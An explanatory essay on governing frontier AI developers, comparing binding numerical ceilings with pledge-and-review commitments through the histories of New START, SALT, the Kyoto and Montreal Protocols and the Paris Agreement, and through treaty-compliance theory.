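# Binding numerical ceilings and pledge-and-review commitments for frontier AI developers

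## What a numerical ceiling is and what pledge-and-review is

Rivals that agree to limit a dangerous activity can do so in two ways. A numerical ceiling is a fixed quantity that no party may exceed. It may be the same for everyone or negotiated separately for each party, and it may or may not be legally binding. Under pledge-and-review, each party sets its own commitment, reports on it, and undergoes periodic review. Governments have tried both approaches in fields including arms control and climate policy. People who want to constrain the development of the most powerful AI systems now have to choose between the two or combine them.

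The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia is an example of a numerical ceiling. It limited each country to 1,550 nuclear warheads on its deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and each decided for itself how to divide them among land-based missiles, submarines and aircraft.

The *Paris Agreement*, which countries concluded in December 2015 under the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC), is an example of pledge-and-review. Each country sets its own target in a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new plan every five years. One government may promise an absolute emissions cut across its whole economy, while a poorer one promises something less strict. Countries then report their emissions and progress, experts review the reports, and every five years countries assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake".

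In AI the parties would be the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. In training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Limiting it is attractive because a developer can estimate it from the number of chips and the running time before the model exists. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A safety framework is the document in which a company publishes the capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Companies write their own frameworks, as a group of them promised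 to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so the starting point for frontier AI looks much more like the Paris Agreement than New START.

### Six features that come apart

Numerical ceilings and pledge-and-review commitments can each vary in at least six separate ways: who sets the number, whether the content is legally binding, what gets counted, who checks compliance, how the parties revise the commitment, and how a party leaves. People comparing the two often conflate these features, using "ceiling" to mean "binding, verified and hard to leave" and "pledge" to mean the opposite.

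*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) splits the legal hardness of an agreement into obligation (whether a rule legally binds the parties), precision (how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret the rules and settle disputes). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The paper rates the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union high on obligation and precision but low on delegation, since no court had authority over them. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, was also fairly precise, but its signatories deliberately made it non-binding.

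Only one of the six features, who sets the number, separates a ceiling from pledge-and-review by definition. The Paris Agreement can blur this distinction because it sets a collective goal of keeping warming "well below 2 °C", but it doesn't give each country its own share of that limit.

Most of the confusion is about legal force. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, classes Paris as a treaty in the full sense, though not every provision creates a legal obligation. Werksman (2019), in *International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, similarly describes a binding treaty that mixes "top-down" elements with "bottom-up" discretion. Countries must prepare, submit and report on a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Their duty to act on it is weaker, since they must only pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" its objectives. A country that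 meets these duties does not break the agreement by missing its target.

Lawyers disagree about how much that "aim" demands. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* reports that Bodansky reads the phrase as an aim with no legal obligation behind it, while another climate lawyer, Lavanya Rajamani, reads it as a binding obligation of conduct, a duty to make the effort whether or not it succeeds. The International Court of Justice has since narrowed countries' freedom to write a weak plan. It gave an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, as IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* reports. According to Earth.org's *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the judges held that countries must use due diligence in setting their NDCs, so that the plans together can limit warming to 1.5 °C. Due diligence is still a standard for effort, and nobody in this dispute treats an NDC as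 a number that a country must meet.

A numerical ceiling can also be non-binding. For example, a few frontier developers could sign a statement, with no legal force, that none of them will train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Abbott and colleagues note that an explicitly non-binding document can have exactly the same content as a treaty or a statute. They add that states sometimes use precise, non-binding texts for standards that each party is willing to follow as long as it expects the others to, and for areas where a legal duty is not politically feasible. Either description could fit AI. A legislature could also make pledge-and-review binding by making it unlawful for companies to depart from the frameworks they wrote for themselves.

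The choice of what to count can matter more than the number. New START counted a deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so a side could stay within the limit of 1,550 warheads and have more than that available. The choice is harder for an AI ceiling. Compute is easy to count but is only an input, while capability is much more directly related to the danger but can't be measured until the parties agree on tests.

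Numerical ceilings and self-written pledges can each exist with or without verification. The two nuclear powers monitored each other with their own satellites, inspected each other's bases, and took disputes to a joint commission. The Paris Agreement has expert reviewers and a compliance committee that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Guzman, a scholar of international law, finds it puzzling that states so often leave dispute settlement or monitoring out of their agreements, since each omission makes their own promises less credible.

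A commitment's structure doesn't determine how easily parties can revise or leave it either. Amending New START required both sides to agree and then repeat the ratification procedure. Under the Paris Agreement, each country revises its own plan, and each new plan should go beyond the last. A company with a voluntary safety framework can strengthen or weaken it alone. New START was easier to leave than the Paris Agreement. A party could leave New START on three months' notice if it stated the extraordinary events that had jeopardized its supreme interests. A country that joins the Paris Agreement must wait three years before giving notice, and withdrawal then normally takes another year. New START's binding ceiling also had a fixed term of ten years, extendable by up to five, and it expired in February 2026 after fifteen years in force, according to Arms Control Association's *New START at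 a Glance*.

### Depth, participation and compliance

In the 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about whether high compliance with treaties was good news. Much the same question would arise if AI companies were found to have kept nearly every promise in their safety frameworks.

The "managerial school" found that states mostly comply with their agreements, for reasons that have little to do with punishment. It attributed breaches to vague wording, governments' lack of capacity to comply, or social and economic changes outside their control. The school therefore recommended consultation, technical and financial help, and openness. It considered sanctions costly and effective mainly against weak countries.

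Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of the finding but disputed the inference. They give the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now have 75 percent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. She counts about the same number of mistakes in each and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras that rehearse less play easier pieces. States similarly choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

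The board member lacked a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of a treaty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Because nobody can observe depth directly, they suggest comparing the treaty with conditions at the time of signing, or with the trend in the years before, and admit that both comparisons are crude.

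Why should depth call for punishment? They model two countries that each set a tariff of 100 percent when left alone, and a treaty that cuts both tariffs by the same proportion. Each country does better when both cut, and better still when it cheats while the other keeps its word. The game repeats, so cheating now brings punishment later. In the usual textbook form of a condition that they state in words, a country keeps the treaty if

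d − c ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (c − n)

where c is its payoff per round while both comply, d its payoff in the round when it cheats, n its payoff when both have gone back to high tariffs, T the number of punishment rounds, and δ the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, here 0.95. The left side is the temptation and the right side is the threat. As the cuts get deeper the temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so T has to rise. In their example a threat of two rounds is enough to hold a 5 percent tariff cut in place. Even punishment without end has finite weight (the sum of the δ terms approaches 19), and it can't support any cut deeper than 37.19 percent. These figures follow from assumed payoffs and predict nothing about real tariffs. The pattern behind them is what counts, and it ought to hold wherever the gain from cheating outruns the gain from cooperating.

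The historical evidence is thinner. Downs and colleagues judge the SALT agreements of the 1970s shallow because SALT II left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. The START treaty that followed cut warheads by 40 percent with no provisions for enforcement, which looks like a counterexample to their theory. They reply that the Soviet system, whose behaviour sets the baseline, had collapsed in the meantime. That's fair, but replies like this make the theory hard to refute. Trade fits the theory better, since governments made retaliation nearly automatic in the same round of talks that deepened their commitments.

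The best example of a numerical ceiling may be the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which set ambitious limits on warships. Two American carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, exceeding the limit of 33,000. The Japanese battleship Yamato was 95 percent heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and was reluctant to respond to those it noticed.

They also concede that it is hard to show how many real problems have this structure. The argument fails in a pure coordination problem, where no one gains by cheating. For AI, it therefore depends largely on whether a developer would gain by training past the limit while its rivals stopped. Commercially it almost certainly would, although a developer that fears losing control of its next model has its own reason to stop.

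Participation, meaning how many of the parties that matter join, is separate from depth and compliance. Bodansky's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* calls legal force a "double-edged sword" because it may keep some states out and lead others to promise less. Abbott and colleagues also don't equate harder law with better law, and cite two of the group, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, for the view that softer arrangements may best accommodate parties with different interests. Hard law, with precise duties and a third party to apply them, makes promises more credible. Soft law is easier to agree on, takes less sovereignty from signatories, and leaves room to learn when nobody understands the problem well.

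The three goals of deep commitments, wide participation and compliance conflict with one another. Deeper commitments give parties more reason to cheat. Penalties can limit cheating, but some parties will refuse to join an arrangement that has them. Without penalties, the parties that do join tend to promise what they already meant to do. A company that writes its own safety framework chooses its own commitments, so an outsider learns little from its clean record without working out what the company would have done with no framework. Ceilings can have the same problem. If developers agreed on a compute cap far above anything they planned to train, they would all comply without changing their plans.

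### Two tests: defection and change

The labels "binding" and "voluntary" are therefore a poor guide to how an arrangement will perform. Two tests are better guides, and they apply to agreements on warheads and carbon emissions as well as AI.

Defection means breaking a commitment, openly or in secret, or leaving it to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Its consequences depend on whether the other parties notice in time and how they respond. Downs and colleagues, citing Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?", argue that openness deters cheating mainly through the reaction that detection provokes. A fixed number should make defection easier to notice, because it is fairly clear when a party exceeds it, whereas a party can miss a vague pledge without anyone being able to prove it. Neither a numerical ceiling nor pledge-and-review provides the reaction by itself.

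Ceilings and pledges also differ in how they handle change in the thing being limited. A ceiling can become outdated even while every party obeys it. This is almost certain to happen to a cap on AI compute, because as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Under New START, a party that believed a new kind of strategic arm was emerging could raise the question in the joint commission, but the other side had no duty to agree to count it. Pledges are easier to update because the parties write their own, but this also makes them easier to weaken.

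## Nuclear arms limits from SALT I to the end of New START

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first ceiling for long-range nuclear weapons in May 1972. The five-year Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. The United States kept its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union kept roughly 1,600. Either side could add submarine tubes, up to a limit, by scrapping older launchers. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads each missile could carry.

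American engineers had already worked out how to mount several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, a design known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle). The US Air Force began deploying Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each in 1970, and the Navy followed a year later with Poseidon, which typically carried about ten. Soviet MIRVs arrived in the mid-1970s. American strategic warheads rose from roughly 5,700 in 1972 to about 9,000 by the end of the decade, and the Soviet total rose from somewhere above 2,000 to at least 5,000. Estimates vary, especially for the Soviet side, but both arsenals clearly grew. Both countries broadly kept to the launcher freeze throughout, and they did not need to violate it to add these warheads.

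The negotiators foresaw the problem with MIRVs. In 1970 each side proposed a ban in a form that the other was almost sure to refuse. Washington wanted on-site inspections, which Moscow wouldn't accept. Moscow wanted to ban production but still allow flight tests, which would have let it catch up. The United States was several years ahead and had little desire to give up its lead. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would be like. SALT I failed to keep up with changing technology partly because the United States was ahead in MIRVs, which the treaty's ceiling did not count.

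Later treaties changed what they counted.

| Treaty | In force | Ceiling for each side | How it counted warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972–1977 | Missile launchers, frozen near existing numbers | Not at all |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | A set number for each type of missile or bomber |
| SORT | 2003–2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | By each side's own method |
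| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers, 1,550 warheads | Actual warheads on missiles, one per bomber |

Under START I, a count of the launchers gave an upper limit on the warheads they could hold. The treaty (State Department, *START Treaty*) also capped each side's total throw-weight, the payload its missiles could lift, at 3,600 metric tons. When START I took effect in 1994, twenty-two years after SALT I, it became the first warhead ceiling in force between the United States and Russia. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. A silo holding several warheads is an attractive target for a first strike, which tempts its owner to fire early in a crisis. Both countries ratified START II, but it never took effect. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) attributes its failure to tension over NATO expansion and to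 the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after which Russia declared START II void.

### What New START counted

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it gave both countries until 5 February 2018 to get under three limits:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
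- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

The third limit guarded against "breakout", in which a side keeps spare launchers and then quickly loads them. Spare missiles had no limit, but each carried a unique identifier and had to stay at declared sites away from the launchers.

For missiles, the parties counted the re-entry vehicles actually mounted, each of which protects one warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. They counted each bomber as one warhead, although the Arms Control Association puts a bomber's maximum load at 16 to 20 weapons. They settled on this arbitrary number because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would have found none to count. A force of 60 bombers used up 60 of the 1,550 warheads allowed, though it could carry 960 to 1,200 weapons at full load.

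New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* disputed the claim that New START cut arsenals by a third. It argued that a country already at the low end of SORT's range would have to remove only 150 warheads, less than nine percent, and that the bomber rule might reduce even that number. The first declarations under the treaty, in February 2011, partly support this criticism. Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already under a limit that it had seven years to meet, while the United States declared 1,800 and had to make cuts. Measured against conditions at the start, one of the yardsticks that Downs and colleagues suggest, the warhead ceiling had some depth for the United States and none for Russia. But this yardstick does not account for what Russia would have deployed later without a treaty.

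Each side had to declare its totals twice a year, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base, and to notify the other when a missile entered or left deployment. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory at Votkinsk. Inspectors could make 18 short-notice visits a year to check the declarations, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts first stated how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, which the hosts could cover to hide their design as long as the number stayed visible. A government that had overloaded some of its missiles risked being caught even though inspectors checked only one, because it could not know which one they would pick. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without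 Limits?* (2026) notes that the rules even covered inspectors' equipment, down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

Satellites did much of the remaining verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. Disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. It could clarify rules and settle technical arguments if both sides agreed, but it couldn't rule against either side. Rose Gottemoeller, the lead US negotiator, told CFR that such arguments were inevitable because no text is clear on every technical detail.

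### Weapons outside the limits

New START let the United States and Russia modernize their forces. A new missile of a kind the treaty already covered came under the limits as soon as it left the factory, and its owner had to exhibit it to the other side. This rule covered Avangard, a Russian warhead carrier that glides and manoeuvres at hypersonic speed, because Avangard sits on a long-range ballistic missile. Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. Good Authority lists hypersonic weapons among those that New START missed, which is too broad because the treaty covered Avangard.

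The treaty had no such automatic rule for unfamiliar kinds of weapons. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from a fighter aircraft. None of these is a land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile or a heavy bomber. The United States could only raise them in the commission, and the parties never brought them under the ceilings. So far these weapons probably add little to an arsenal of Russia's size, but they show how a party can develop weapons that fall outside a treaty's definitions, as both sides did with MIRVs in the 1970s.

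New START also did not limit warheads in storage or tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield. US officials have estimated Russia's tactical stockpile at between 1,000 and 2,000 weapons, against about 200 American ones. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, has called Russia's lead in this category an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The parties recognized in the preamble that missile defence affects the balance of offensive weapons, but the treaty didn't limit either side's interceptors.

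### Russia's suspension in 2023

The United States and Russia agreed to pause on-site inspections under New START in 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. On 21 February 2023, nearly a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms control talks. Russia would meanwhile keep to the treaty's three limits.

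New START had no suspension clause, but Russia suspended its participation anyway. Withdrawal would have ended the treaty and freed the United States from its ceilings too. By suspending, Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges at once while both sides continued to observe the limits. The United States replied in March 2023 that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound, but no court could rule on the dispute.

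The United States retaliated in kind. It withheld its own twice-yearly data from March 2023 and its notifications from June, and it refused Russian inspections of American bases, but it did not exceed the limits. This punishment was mild, since it deprived Russia only of information, and it did not bring Russia back. The United States could have responded more harshly by loading more warheads, but that would have destroyed the part of the treaty that Russia still claimed to observe.

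The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, judged that satellites could probably still give each side confidence that the other was keeping to the 700 and 800 limits. The 1,550-warhead limit was harder to check, because satellites can see silos and submarines but can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, the United States had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but could not certify compliance. Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Routine movements could cause such a breach, because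 a submarine's warheads leave the count when it goes into long-term maintenance and return when it does. Without notifications, American analysts had much less information to track these changes. The department added that even full inspections and data would have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

New START's warhead limit was clear, but the United States couldn't determine whether Russia was complying. It could have detected several hundred extra warheads, but perhaps not ten. The State Department called the possible excess a serious compliance concern but concluded that it didn't threaten US national security. Both judgements are reasonable when each side has about 1,550 deployed warheads, because a few more barely affect the balance. The same margin of error would matter much more under a ceiling of, say, fifty.

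### Expiry in February 2026

In 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension in exchange for a warhead freeze and new verification measures, and Russia refused. Presidents Joe Biden and Putin agreed to a full five-year extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the original term ended. The treaty allowed only one extension, so it could not run past 5 February 2026.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but without inspections or data exchange. The two countries had observed limits that were not legally binding before. When SALT I's freeze expired in October 1977, both said they would keep to it while they negotiated SALT II. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, which stalled after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments broadly observed its limits until President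 Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes 2026 as the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons. This is slightly imprecise, since the caps of the early 1980s had no legal force either.

President Donald Trump said Putin's proposal sounded "like a good idea", but the United States never formally answered it. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that if New START "expires, it expires" and that he would get a better agreement. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding just before the deadline. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but US officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February.

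The day after, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that a replacement would have to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the new kinds, and the rapid growth of China's arsenal. China has never accepted a limit on its strategic weapons. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, reports in *The End of New START* that the stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 and that the Pentagon expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030.

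The American argument is that a ceiling negotiated with one rival can become too low when there are two. If China builds more missile silos, US planners have more targets to cover with the same 1,550 warheads. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, made this argument to CFR and called for a modest "upload", meaning more warheads on existing missiles. The argument is serious, and no counting rule can fix this weakness in bilateral ceilings. But China's entire stockpile is still well under half of what New START let the United States and Russia each deploy, and those two countries own more than 5,000 warheads each. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, also doubts that a US increase would help, since Russia and China could both respond with increases.

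Insisting on China's participation has so far produced no talks. China says the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. CFR raises the possibility that the demand to include China is a "poison pill" for a deal with Moscow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, some members of Congress want a new treaty and mutual observance of the old limits, while others stress Russia's record of noncompliance.

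### What has happened since

Six days after New START expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as" the United States did not exceed them. The United States has made no matching promise. Asked whether there was a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the limits, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said he knew of none, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

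In March 2026 the Trump administration announced a review of the US nuclear programme. One of its main themes is a larger and more varied arsenal, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*, which cites an article in Foreign Affairs. The Romanian newspaper still put the United States and Russia at about 1,550 deployed warheads each. In August, six months after New START expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ["How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"] (2026) reported that the two governments had no dialogue under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. By late September Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", and he expected any negotiation to take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have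 Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no start date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no plans for arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. In less than a year, the two largest nuclear powers had gone from a verified ceiling, at least on paper, to a promise to talk that sets no limits.

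The lost ceiling matters because both countries have spare warheads and room to load them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, though this would take years. Its submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500 over many months, as each boat returned to port. Its bombers could be loaded fastest, with hundreds of weapons added within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and could also load its bombers. At the extreme, which the Federation considers highly unlikely, both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals. Congress has already provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the United States had closed to comply with New START.

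The expiry also ended reporting requirements inside the United States. While New START was in force, the executive branch had to warn the Senate of any sign that Russia planned to break out of the limits, and certify each year that US satellites and other monitoring systems were good enough to check Russian compliance. NTI wants Congress to write replacements for these duties into its annual defence bill.

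### Did the ceilings hold?

On the favourable reading, New START worked for fifteen years. Both countries met the limits on time, and neither is known to have gone far past them, even while Russia was fighting a war against a country the United States was arming. Each could plan its forces without guessing what the other would deploy. The limits also changed what both sides deployed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia appears to have removed warheads from some of its missiles to stay under 1,550, so the treaty constrained Russia more than the country's 2011 declaration implies.

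Sceptics argue that the ceilings held only while both governments wanted them. In 2023 Republican members of the House Armed Services Committee said that agreements that "cannot be enforced" do nothing for US security. Russia dropped verification when it wanted leverage over Ukraine, and faced almost no consequences. The United States let the limits lapse once it wanted more freedom to respond to China. Both governments had also planned their modernization programmes around the New START force levels, so complying was easy as long as those plans stood. Large increases would have competed for money with replacement missiles, submarines and bombers that were already late and over budget.

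The sceptics explain the treaty's end better. The public record has no clear case of a government that wanted to go well past 1,550 warheads and stayed below that number because the treaty was binding. But the sceptics understate how much each side's willingness to accept limits depended on what it knew about the other. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen and commanders then ask for more weapons. Under that pressure, a government can stop wanting a limit even if its rival is still keeping to it. Lavrov's moratorium depends on American restraint, and Russia no longer receives the declarations or makes the inspections that would help confirm it.

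## Binding emission targets: the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols

New START had only two parties, and each could watch the other's silos by satellite. Environmental treaties have to get many governments to keep to a numerical limit, and most of those governments would benefit from other countries' cuts whether or not they made their own. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 both set legally binding ceilings. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The Kyoto Protocol limited greenhouse gases.

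World emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent by the mid-2000s, according to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Carbon dioxide emissions, however, rose by 32 percent between 1988 and 2004.

### Kyoto's targets and its penalty

Only industrialized countries had targets under Kyoto, and the overall aim was a cut of at least 5 percent. The Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) lists each country's target as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. A country's ceiling for 2008–2012 was that percentage of its base-year emissions, multiplied by five. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 percent could therefore emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. If it emitted less, it could sell the surplus or save it for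 a later period.

The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, compared the targets with emissions in 2005, leaving out forests and land use:

| Party | Target, against base year | Emissions in 2005, against base year | Distance from target, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Community | −8% | −1.5% | 6.5 above |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | 12.9 above |
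| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | 31.3 above |
| United States | −7% | +16.3% | 23.3 above |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | 28.7 below |

Russia's surplus emission allowances came from the collapse of Soviet industry, and climate negotiators called them "hot air". A country that bought them could comply without anyone emitting less than they would have anyway.

The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. In July 1997, before the conference, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President George W. Bush cited that vote when he rejected Kyoto in March 2001. The treaty did not penalize countries for staying out. It could take effect only with 55 members, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, the largest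 emitter, the treaty needed nearly all the other industrialized countries, which gave them bargaining power. Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. Russia's ratification brought Kyoto into force in February 2005.

In 2001 governments agreed on what would happen to a country that missed its target. The draft rules in UNFCCC (2005) set up a committee with one branch to help countries comply and another to enforce the targets. A country that exceeded its ceiling would lose 1.3 times the excess from its ceiling for the next period.

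Barrett explains why this penalty could not work. The 130 tonnes came off a ceiling that the parties had not yet negotiated, and Kyoto required a country's written consent to any change in its own target. A country facing the penalty could therefore hold out for a next ceiling high enough to offset it, or exceed that one too and carry the penalty forward again. Any legally binding penalty also required an amendment, which the parties never adopted. They could suspend a violator from emissions trading, but barring a large seller of permits, for example, would have raised the price for every buyer, including countries that had complied.

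The Kyoto Protocol relied on a country that missed its target to carry out its own penalty, whereas the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets the injured country impose penalties on the offender. After the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002 and lost the case at the WTO, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American products, including Florida citrus, for December 2003. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin.

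Canada left before anyone could test the penalty. Kyoto let a party withdraw at any time after its first three years, on one year's notice. Canada gave notice in December 2011, and its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying enough credits to comply would have cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended, so Canada was no longer bound by its target. On Barrett's reasoning, it could have stayed in, missed its target and negotiated a loose ceiling for the next period. Its decision to leave may mean that its government wanted to avoid a formal breach, though much less than it wanted to avoid the cost of complying.

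### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

All 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, 2016). Nine of them emitted more than their ceilings and bought credits to cover the difference. By Downs and colleagues' argument, this record does not show that the treaty worked, because that depends on what the countries would have emitted without one.

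Statistical studies disagree about whether Kyoto targets reduced emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, compared 40 countries between 1995 and 2007 and estimated that a target cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent. When they included the carbon emitted in making traded goods, they found that the same countries' total carbon footprints had not changed, because they imported more. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, used countries without targets to estimate what those with targets would otherwise have emitted, and also found a reduction of about 7 percent. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, used a related method and found very little evidence of a reduction among the major emitters. A modest domestic cut is plausible, but the result on imports matters more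 for the climate, because carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted.

### Montreal's phase-outs and trade ban

In September 1987, the Montreal Protocol set a target of cutting CFCs by 50 percent by 1998, a compromise between the 95 percent cut the United States wanted and the freeze the European Community wanted. The parties later tightened the limits. The current text, in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), required industrialized countries to cut CFC production and consumption to 25 percent of the 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential. Developing countries that consumed little also had to reach zero, but had ten more years to comply. Richer countries pay into a fund that covers developing countries' costs, and had contributed $2.27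 billion by July 2007.

The Montreal Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Because it limits both production and consumption, a country can't comply by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead. Since 1993, parties have not been allowed to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so those exports count towards their consumption limits.

Parties also had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. The treaty provided for a further ban on importing products that contain CFCs. Non-parties were exempt if a meeting of the parties found that they were keeping to the limits anyway, so the bans were aimed at countries that went on using the chemicals. The bans also discouraged withdrawal, because a party that leaves becomes a non-party and loses access to this trade. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can withdraw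 on a year's notice, as under Kyoto, but none has done so.

Some parties have broken the Montreal Protocol's limits. Russia told the other parties in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 phase-out. They funded the closure of its CFC plants and restricted its exports, and production ended around 2000. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country should have stopped making by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and emissions fell again. The second case is more worrying, since it went unreported for years and was discovered only because scientists could measure the gas in the air.

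### Was the ozone problem simply easier?

Both treaties set legally binding numbers, so legal form alone can't explain why Montreal did so much better than Kyoto. Barrett sees the same conflict between depth, participation and compliance that appears in the older debate about treaties. For example, adding penalties may lead parties to weaken the targets so that nobody is penalized.

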